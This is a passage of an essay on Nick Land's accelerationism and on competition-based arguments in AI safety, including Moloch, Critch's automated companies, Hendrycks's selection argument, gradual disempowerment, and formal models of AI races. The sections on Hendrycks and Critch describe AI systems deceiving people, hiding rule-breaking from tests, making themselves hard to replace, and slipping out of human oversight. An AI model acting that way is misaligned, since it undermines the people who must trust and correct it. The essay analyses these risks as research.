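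The standard is reasonable, but thermostats meet it more easily than avalanches do. A thermostat turns up the heating when someone opens a window, while an avalanche piles up against a strong enough wall. Positive feedback alone produces growth without a target, so Land's case for a purpose depends on step 4, where capital meets an obstacle and finds another route.

The Factory Acts give step 4 some support, because mill owners made up for the shorter hours in other ways. But the owners chose those methods themselves, for ordinary business reasons, and the legal limits still took effect. An industry that returned to its old course after every restriction would be better evidence for Land's claim, if the interests of its owners and managers could not explain why it did.

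### What would count against the view

Land accepts in *Teleoplexy* that research might disconfirm his theory. He says that accelerationists must eventually measure the intelligence of the process or "disintegrate trying", but doesn't explain how they could measure it. Some of his other statements make the theory hard to refute. Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, quotes his early view that capitalism has never existed "as an achieved system" because politics has always restrained competition. A supporter of the theory can then attribute slow growth to political restraint and fast growth to capitalism's own drive.

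Land doesn't see financial crises as a problem for his claim either. *Meltdown* includes a "terminal speculative bubble crisis" in its account of the takeoff, and Land later wrote that capitalism's self-destruction "is what capitalism is". Others drew a different lesson from the 2008 crash, and Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) describes early accelerationism as an attempt to understand why it had not brought about a new kind of society. A crash followed by recovery is weak evidence either way, because Marxists and ordinary economists expect those too. A lasting fall in computing investment that no war or ban explained would count against step 1. So would a physical limit, and Tuomas thinks Land pays too little attention to the climate crisis.

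Successful regulation is a better test. If all the competing states kept a limit on AI for decades, and development neither moved elsewhere nor returned to its old path, step 4 would fail as a general law. Land could call this containment and say that the tendency was still there and would resume once the limit ended, but he would have to give up the claim that nobody can stop it.

If Land is right about step 5, investment should keep growing while the share of output that people consume falls towards zero. He would be wrong about where the process leads if AI companies still depended on human customers no matter how capable their models became.

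### From "no one can steer" to "no one should"

On 16 October 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to Kris Yotam's wiki, one of its fifteen parts is titled "The Techno-Capital Machine", and the manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints". The list includes Land, though d'Ancona notes in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* that Land would firmly deny being an optimist.

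Andreessen kept the idea of the machine but dropped step 5, the claim that nobody can steer the future. In a newspaper column that Open Source Ecology reposted, the journalist Elizabeth Spiers describes his vision as one in which the machine produces everything good in the world and technologists shape the future. That vision implies that people can steer it. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a technology industry movement with similar aims. Noys writes that it borrows from Land and science fiction, and wants deregulated AI development to spread consciousness, human or otherwise, through the universe.

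Land sometimes made recommendations too, as when he called for "ever more uninhibited marketization" in *Machinic Desire*. But if nobody can steer the process, there is no need to tell people to leave it alone. Andreessen wrote that "our enemy is deceleration", a line Grosser kept in *Techno Optimist Manifesto*, where he blacked out most of Andreessen's text. Deceleration is worth opposing only if it is possible. If it is, people can steer AI development, and whether they should slow it down depends on the likely results.

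Nor does the fact that people can't prevent something make it good. Nobody can prevent earthquakes, but people still build stronger houses.

One could also connect the two claims by adding the premise that people should stop trying to steer if their attempts always fail and do damage. That argument is valid, but it needs evidence about what regulation has done, and the switch to unleaded petrol and the safety rules for medicines count against it.

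Andreessen also makes a more familiar argument, reported in Fortune (2023), that free markets lift people out of poverty, while centralised systems have no need to look after the individual. Hayek would have agreed, and the argument doesn't require capital to have a goal of its own. Like Hayek's argument, it is limited because prices leave out harm to people outside the transaction. The claim that capital is autonomous makes Andreessen's optimism harder to defend, because there is no particular reason a process with its own goal would serve human welfare, and Land doesn't expect it to.

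## Arguments from selection in AI safety research

In his July 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that competition keeps a system going even when everyone in it hates it. He drew on Nick Land's writing and on Allen Ginsberg's poem about Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice. Land welcomed where competition was heading, whereas Alexander was appalled by it. AI safety researchers have since made related arguments, which rely on selection and mostly don't require capital to have a purpose.

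### Alexander's fish farms and rats

In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand companies farm fish in the same lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. The table extends his figures.

| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
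| **0** | $700 | – |
| **1** | $699 | $999 |
| **400** | $300 | $600 |
| **700** | $0 | $300 |
| **1,000** | – | $0 |

A farmer who disconnects the filter saves $300 a month and loses $1 to the extra pollution, whatever the others do. Once everyone has disconnected, nobody earns anything. A voluntary pact doesn't help much, because each farmer does best by breaking it while the others keep it. The problem has the same structure as the two-company race, but with a thousand players, and changing the payoffs would solve it too. A fine of $300 a month would be enough to keep every filter running.

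Alexander's rats reach a similar result without calculating anything. They settle on an island full of food and spend their time making art. After a few generations there are ten thousand of them and not enough to eat. Some give up art to look for food, and fewer of their young die, so their way of life spreads until no rat makes art. Alexander concludes from ten such cases that when competitors can do better by giving something up, those who give it up prosper, and the others copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, without whatever they gave up. Likewise, an AI developer that cuts a month of testing gains a month on its rivals only until they do the same.

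Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on an economics blog, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 percent selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were 95 percent selfish. In the lake example, it would not change if 95 percent selfish means valuing a neighbour's dollar at five cents. One farmer's filter brings the other 999 farmers $999 in total, which he would value at about $50, but the filter costs $300. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents each to install it. If the filter cost $40, mild generosity would be enough, so the outcome depends heavily on how much restraint costs.

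The farmers on the lake who keep their filters are also ruined slowly. They still earn $300 a month when 400 others have disconnected theirs, and their profit reaches zero only at 700. The rats lose their art because they live on the edge of starvation, but a company with money to spare can keep up a costly practice for years. Alexander recognised that spare resources and the need to please customers and workers hold the process back, though he feared that technology would weaken these limits. Competition tends to remove the safety measures that nobody pays for, but some measures help a company win, since customers don't want a model that deletes their files.

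### Critch's automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more general pattern, the robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to continue no matter which people or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave.

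Critch's main story begins with software that makes management decisions. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so the others hand over more and more of their management to it, sometimes including the chief executive's job. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities start trading mainly with each other, and replace their remaining workers on generous terms. They also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators no longer have a paper trail. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people realise that these companies are using up farmland, water and oxygen, society depends on the companies too much to shut them down.

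Critch then changes who does what, but the ending stays the same. In one version the companies automate engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate themselves and keep the business. In the bank version, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries boom, and stricter ones either follow or lose importance, which illustrates the system-level claim. In the fastest version, automated organisations give away houses, cars and yachts to people who might otherwise oppose them.

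Critch attributes the ending his stories share to a control loop, in which competition keeps removing slower ways of producing things, including human ones. Such a loop corrects for disturbances, so some of Land's readers would say that it has a goal. But Critch advises against treating these processes as agents, and his argument doesn't require them to be agents. His stories illustrate what it would mean for the process to be robust, but they are weak evidence that the real process is robust, since one author wrote them all. Stronger evidence would have to come from actual markets.

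Commenters on the post asked why a company would end up starving its shareholders if its software did what the shareholders wanted, since it could compete as hard as any other company and still pay them the proceeds. Critch answered that boards would check on their software less and less because checking slowed the company down, even as they wished other boards would stop cutting back on their own checks.

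The disagreement is over how much growth a company gives up by serving people. Suppose one automated company reinvests all its profit and grows by 30 percent a year. A rival that gives 1 percent of its profit to people grows by 29.7 percent a year, and after thirty years it is only about 7 percent smaller. But if waiting for human approval cuts the rival's growth to 15 percent, the company that doesn't wait is 3.4 times as large after ten years. Providing for people might therefore slow a company's growth only slightly, even if keeping them in charge slows it a lot.

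### Hendrycks and the conditions for natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution could apply to AI systems. He starts from three conditions associated with the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble the ones they came from (retention), and some variants must leave more successors than others (differential success). AI systems could meet these conditions without genes, because companies train many different models, build new ones from earlier designs and data, and keep those that perform well or sell.

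Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread, in the biologist's sense of behaviour that helps a system's own kind to multiply at the expense of others. Companies and armies under pressure will give more power to systems that get results, and a system may get better results by deceiving people or making itself hard to replace. Animals often cooperate because they are related or return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either reason for cooperating would protect humans for long, since AI systems are not our relatives and might soon have little to gain from our favours.

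Animal breeders use a formula that shows how the three conditions work together:

*R* = *h*²*S*

In the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, *S* is how far the parents that breeders choose differ from the average, *h*² is the fraction of that difference their offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting change in the next generation. Suppose AI models score 50 on average for willingness to break rules, and the ones developers build on score 54 because rule-breakers finish more tasks. *S* is then 4. If successors inherit half of that difference, the next generation averages 52, and ten generations of the same selection raise the average to 70. *S* would be zero if all models behaved alike or rule-breaking brought no advantage. If developers trained the tendency out of every generation, *h*² would be zero and the tendency would not build up.

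Developers can therefore interrupt the process without ending competition, provided their training changes how models behave outside tests as well as in them. A model that hides its rule-breaking may score as well as one that obeys the rules, so choosing models by their scores could preserve both kinds.

### How strong the selection is, and who does the selecting

Selection among the companies themselves is probably weak, because with so few of them, luck matters almost as much as a moderate advantage. In the Moran process, a simple model from population genetics, one member at a time is copied in proportion to its success, and the copy replaces another member at random. If there are five companies, about the number of frontier developers, and one adopts a new practice such as shorter testing, the practice spreads to all five 20 percent of the time by luck, even if it brings no advantage.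 A 10 percent advantage raises that chance to 24 percent. Among a thousand companies, the same advantage raises the chance from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent.

Large cash reserves weaken selection further, whether they come from investors or, as at Google, from advertising revenue. If frontier developers behave alike, that is more likely because they face the same incentives or copy each other than because the market has eliminated the cautious ones.

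Selection can be much stronger among AI models than among companies. Developers train and discard many versions, release new ones every few months, and may run millions of copies of the successful ones. Hendrycks's argument is therefore more convincing about which AI systems spread than about which companies survive.

Which traits spread depends on who is choosing and what they reward. People turned the descendants of wolves into dogs by keeping and breeding the friendlier animals. Developers and customers also choose which AI models to keep, so the process is closer to breeding than to life in the wild. Competition still matters, because developers who fear being overtaken may take less care over how their models behave. Hendrycks recommends designing the motives of AI systems carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. A law that kept untested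 models off the market would do some of this by changing which models survive, much as moving the filling stations in Alchian's example changes which drivers can keep going.

### Systems that no longer need people

Alexander worried that markets and democracies would find ways around their dependence on human beings. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this worry into a full argument. They think economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well because they needed people's participation. Voting and boycotts also helped, partly because people could withhold something these systems needed. If AI replaces human participation, people could lose control even if no AI system rebels and no single advance is dramatic.

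Pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay mostly because they do useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose income and with it their influence over what companies produce. Businesses that insist on close human oversight fall behind. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace.

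Ideas have also depended on people, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write for each other could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and newspapers wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models now adopt the same personality with little prompting.

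States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies, with automated police and administration, might need its citizens even less.

Attempts to fix one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. In the milder outcome they describe, people grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

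The argument also changes Fred Block's account of why governments give way to investors. Governments have also depended on workers and soldiers. If AI ends that dependence while governments still need investment, business will have even more influence than Block described.

People don't lose all their power when they stop being useful. Pensioners do little paid work but receive a large share of public spending, because they vote and because workers expect to grow old themselves. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. People who secure rights while they have leverage may therefore keep those rights after losing it. Norway is an imperfect comparison because it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army, and AI might remove that need.

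### Resistance and technological determinism

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh leave out people fighting back. He argues that both include positive feedback, which makes the danger grow, but no negative feedback to slow it down. Workers who lose their jobs may organise, as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. People may also resist when machines seem to limit their freedom. Countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds, so he considers a uniform worldwide decline unlikely.

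Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI makes people react strongly enough to redirect AI development. This point could come before the technology does. A prediction that nobody can stop AI might then frighten people into stopping it, which would make the prediction false.

*Gradual Disempowerment* already answers part of this criticism. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether states, markets and public opinion might keep each other in check, but point out that harmful influence can also spread between them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues also propose mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

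Jedlička's argument about protest is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues mostly expect AI-equipped security forces to contain protest, which could eventually become true, but people would have years to organise first. Organised workers helped to win the Factory Acts under much worse conditions. But Jedlička's own examples are mixed. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and mechanisation continued. He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before anyone revolts. His critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

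Jedlička traces the problem to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, had defended a limited form of this view in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He thought technology looks more or less autonomous depending on the scale at which it is studied. Historians who study a single invention find people arguing about it, changing it and sometimes refusing it. Over centuries and across continents, societies with more productive economies and stronger armies tend to conquer the others, outgrow them or serve as their model. Economic and military competition therefore limits how societies can develop in the long run, although their members can make uncompetitive choices for a while. Dafoe called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

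Railways, one of Jedlička's examples, fit Dafoe's account well. Parliament settled a conflict over track widths with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped the same width replace more than twenty others. Either country could have adopted a different width, but a major industrial power could hardly have done without railways. The choice between publishing AI models' weights and keeping them private may resemble the choice of track width, because either option is possible and the decision may be hard to reverse.

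Dafoe's mechanism supports the company-level claim over long periods and, because states compete as well, much of the system-level claim. It doesn't support the autonomy claim, since technology only appears to choose its own path. It is also little help in estimating how long a country or company can resist competitive pressure. A five-year delay would hardly show up in a history of several centuries, but it could be very valuable to people trying to make AI safe.

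### Profit or competition of any kind

AI researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the difficulty of making AI systems act as people intend. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, the ecological economist Daniel O'Neill and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy pursuing endless growth is not aligned with human welfare, so the AI it produces is unlikely to be either. They want an economy that aims to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits. Their proposals include non-profit or cooperative ownership of AI labs, a preference for tools over systems that act on their own, and an international research body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

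Another proposal is to cap the energy or computing power that AI uses. If a new model needs half as much energy per task but people give it three times as many tasks, total energy use rises by 50 percent. A cap would prevent that increase, and developers would have to choose between serving customers and training larger models. A cap that applied to every developer would be a way to steer AI development, whether or not the rest of the economy kept growing.

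O'Neill and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that building human-level AI in a growth economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth. Developers train models to predict text and complete tasks, and a company's desire for growth doesn't automatically become its model's goal. The economy more clearly affects which models companies build and how quickly they release them.

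If profit drives the AI race, turning AI labs into non-profits should calm it. Marx would have expected some effect, since he traced the drive to accumulate to capital itself. Luhmann's theory has no such drive, so it gives less reason to expect a race. Alexander, Critch and Dafoe argue that any kind of competition can drive a race, whether or not the competitors seek profit. Alexander's examples include armies and cancer cells as well as sweatshops. Critch imagines two countries that set up automatic retaliation systems to deter each other. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Kulveit and colleagues cite a claim from research on rival states that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

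History suggests that rivals race for reasons broader than profit. The space race had hardly any customers, and non-profit labs could still compete for staff, prestige and government support. But profit helps to explain how large the AI race is and what it produces. Governments competing only for security might build AI for weapons and code-breaking but not for office work. Removing profit would therefore probably make the race smaller and change its direction, but would not end it while governments still feared each other. Conversely, an arms treaty between the United States and China would still leave their companies free to compete for customers.

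### The authority this would require

If no competitor can safely stop alone, somebody has to act for all of them. Critch proposes reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies and countries to deal with each other. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination because, if some countries hold back alone, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. O'Neill and colleagues want AI to be governed as a global commons. Alexander went furthest and hoped for a superintelligent AI with human values, a "Gardener" powerful enough to end destructive competition everywhere.

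Alexander warned that someone with the power to coordinate everything might turn out to be a Stalin. He also took seriously the argument that a monarch stands outside competition, having already won it. But monarchs have to keep generals and officials loyal, and some of those people want the throne, so monarchs still face competition. Rival states and the need for willing subjects have at least limited how badly rulers could behave, but a world authority with automated police would face neither limit.

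The fish farmers could manage with an inspector who can check a thousand filters and fine anyone who has switched one off, which takes much less power than a monarch has. A coalition of governments that inspected only the largest AI training runs would likewise need far less power than a Gardener. Companies would then look for advantages in whatever the inspectors didn't check, as Baran and Sweezy's giant firms did. The coalition could tolerate most of this competition, because a contest over better office software endangers few people. It could ask for wider powers only where the new competition was dangerous.

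## What formal models of AI races show

The power a coalition of governments would need to slow AI development depends on how hard competition pushes each company. Economists and mathematicians have tried to calculate that pressure with models that reduce a race to a few quantities, such as the value of winning and the risk of disaster. Nobody knows those quantities for AI, so the models can't predict what companies will do. They are more useful for working out what one must assume to conclude that no company can slow down alone.

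### How much safety a lead can buy

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

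A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. The follower's AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth that much. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The follower overtakes if

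*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level it can choose without losing the race, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. With the same lead and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the teams are level, both choose zero safety and disaster is certain.

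The leader can thus give up some of its lead to improve safety. Amodei treats the democracies' lead over China in the same way. The follower's precautions make no one safer, because it loses the race and only the winner's precautions count.

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues chose each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ = 2 and *e* = 1.

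| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability, even its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team knows every capability** | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. An exception is when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

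Information about rivals' capabilities also tends to make the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close to each other have a reason to cut corners. If that were true of AI companies, telling rivals about their progress would be a bad idea. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced the result to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. When luck also matters, making every team's capabilities known to the others is often safer than keeping them private, since teams that find they are far apart compete less. Luck surely matters in AI research, so the warning against openness looks weak.

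### Customers, shared disasters and liability

The score *c* − *s* implies that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Suppose instead that customers prefer safer models and the revenue they bring in offsets half of the lost speed. The score becomes *c* − *s*/2, so the follower has to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and the leader can maintain a safety level of 2Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent.

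It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which reviews formal models of this kind, leaves open when users' trust slows a risky race and when it speeds one up. Customers would probably notice if an AI model leaked their documents, but few could tell whether it would help a stranger plan an attack.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the cost of a shared catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's decision because it is the same whoever is first. Suppose a company earns 10 if it is first and 2 if it is second, and there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that costs it 100 in either case. Being first is worth 10 − 30 = −20, and being second is worth 2 − 30 = −28. The company therefore races, even though it would prefer that nobody built the AI.

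Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found the same behaviour in a model where firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why an executive would sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it.

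Liability for damage doesn't cancel out, because only the company that caused the disaster has to pay. If a court would charge the first company an extra 40 after a disaster, being first is worth 10 − 30 − 12 = −32, and the company prefers to be second. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after the worst disasters there might be no court to collect the money. Liability is therefore more promising for accidents that the company and the courts would survive.

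### Races in which unsafe behaviour spreads

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled a race driven by selection, in which teams in a population compete in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn more. Unsafe teams are faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

The payoffs are simple when the race is short and the final prize matters much more than income along the way. If half the prize counts as 1 and unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, two safe teams get 1 each. Two unsafe teams earn at 1.5 times that rate, so each gets 1.5 multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. An unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize at the faster rate, so it gets 3 multiplied by the same chance, and the safe team gets nothing.

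| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Unsafe behaviour |
| **50%** | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Unsafe behaviour |
| **70%** | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Unsafe behaviour |
| **90%** | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Safe behaviour |

When the risk is below 33 percent, the teams do better if they are all unsafe. Above 78 percent, safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Regulation makes the teams better off only between those two figures, where they would all gain from safety but unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator who ignores the risk level may suppress useful innovation. This conclusion is limited because they measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to people outside the race.

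Regulators may be able to avoid holding back innovation by punishing only teams that break a promise to act safely. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* reports that later versions of the model (2022) compared two kinds of punishment. Punishing all unsafe behaviour helped when the risk was in the middle range but held back innovation when it was low. Punishing only teams that broke a voluntary safety commitment also helped in the middle range, without holding back innovation at low risk. Voluntary pledges can therefore be useful if someone punishes teams that break them.

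In the row for 70 percent, unlike the one above it, an unsafe team gets only 0.9 against a safe rival, less than the 1 it would get by being safe too, so no team in an entirely safe population has a reason to cut corners. Unsafe behaviour still spreads in a mixed population, because teams can't count on their rivals to be safe and a safe team loses everything when it meets an unsafe one.

### Grace's Trojan horse and the stag hunt

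Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that AI is clearly an arms race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace distinguishes between people who are racing and people whose interests require them to race. Her first example is a group of chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so their chess won't win them anything. She then imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside the horses by watching its neighbours do this.

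The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination as hopeless. Both arguments hold only if racing really is in each competitor's interest. *Racing to the Precipice* can't test this, because the teams in its model can't choose not to build the AI.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, adds that option. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*, in which case both sides lose *D*. If the winner keeps control, it gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. The table gives one side's payoffs when *W* is 1 and *D* is 9.

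| | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither builds** | 0 | 0 |
| **It builds alone** | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| **Both build** | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| **Only the other side builds** | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5 percent, this is the prisoner's dilemma from the two-company table, but at 20 percent it becomes a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each goes after the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. At 20 percent, building alone is worse for each side than leaving AI unbuilt, so each builds only if it fears that the other will.

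Pausing can be the better choice only when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10 percent here. If losing control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, that threshold falls to 1 percent. The more dangerous both sides believe AI to be, the less they have to trust each other. Pausing is the better choice if the chance that the other side pauses is above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). With the original values of *W* and *D*, that is 81 percent when *q* is 12 percent, but only 44 percent when *q* is 20 percent.

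Hunter Ash, quoted in the LessWrong post, argues that deterrence can't work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons, because building a superintelligent AI amounts to using it, and a country that has paused can't retaliate. Even if he is right, a side in a stag hunt doesn't need to be deterred if it expects the other to pause, because it would be worse off building alone than pausing too.

A larger problem is that both sides have to believe in the danger. If one side puts *q* at 5 percent, it will build regardless of what the other does. The other side, which puts *q* at 20 percent, then gets −1.8 if it builds and −2.6 if it pauses, so it builds too. Trust is also harder with more competitors. If a company has four rivals and each is 80 percent likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all four pause is only 41 percent.

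In a stag hunt, part of the company-level claim therefore still holds, since a company that pauses while others build gets the worst result in the table. But the companies as a group are not forced to race. If they all think the danger is large enough, an agreement needs inspections to show that everyone is keeping it, but may not need penalties. The stag hunt also strengthens Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that racing makes opponents more likely to race, because one side's racing can destroy an agreement that both wanted, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the opponent would have raced anyway.

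### When two firms can pace themselves

Companies can also adjust their speed in response to their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would limit their speed without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, and safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The firms risk a disaster only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster would end all profits for both.

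Suppose that the safe level of AI development rises at half the firms' top speed, and that the risk of disaster is constant above that level. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by about 20 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by about 10 percent. Their profits therefore grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and by 5 percent if both keep to the safe speed. Keeping to the safe speed costs them 5 percentage points of profit growth a year, so they can sustain it only if the risk of disaster is at least 5 percent a year.

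A firm gives up more by slowing down when its rival races regardless, about 10 percent a year. Between 5 and 10 percent, the firms may therefore either race or pace, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 10 percent, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. If safety improved at 80 percent of top speed, the thresholds would fall to 2 and 4 percent. Faster safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, as well as making AI safer directly.

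In the middle range, the threat of a renewed race deters both firms from cheating, so it matters how soon each can detect the other's cheating. A firm that can hide its new models for a year can gain the equivalent of half a year's progress at top speed before its rival responds. Outside evaluators who watch a firm's internal work could shorten that delay.

Openness doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that stop for good and learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. Each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster. When trust is moderate, they might both stop on an agreed date, but if the delay is shorter, each may keep going until it has seen the other stop. An even shorter delay solves this problem, because a firm that stops first can expect its rival to respond quickly.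 Monitoring that shortens the delay only somewhat might therefore do more harm than good.

A different proposal is to reward cooperation directly. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes an intermediary that helps AI labs share computing power and data, and excludes labs from future deals if they try to bypass it. Sharing speeds up progress, which raises the risk of catastrophe, so the intermediary charges a fee equal to the cost of that added risk. Setting the fee would require someone to estimate the cost of a catastrophe in money, and collecting the fee in advance doesn't prevent a catastrophe.

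### Does more competition always mean more speed?

In the model of firms dividing their resources between speed and safety, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, gives a numerical example. In it, two racing labs take almost 28 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three labs take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance, and four take less than 15 months, with an 81 percent chance.

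In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and four other economists compared patents by British companies in ordinary industries with the strength of competition in those industries. Innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition and lower at both extremes.

The explanation depends on how close the firms are technologically. Suppose two equally advanced firms earn 10 each, and a firm that gets ahead earns 20 while the other earns nothing. Getting ahead and catching up are then each worth 10. If fiercer competition cuts the earnings of equally advanced firms to 2, getting ahead is worth 18 but catching up is worth only 2, so equally advanced firms innovate more and firms that have fallen behind innovate less. Because one of two equally advanced firms soon pulls ahead, very fierce competition leaves many industries with one leader and a follower that has little reason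 to catch up.

The evidence for the upside-down U is mixed. In 2013, the economist Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data. Patents are also a poor measure of how fast an industry's best product improves.

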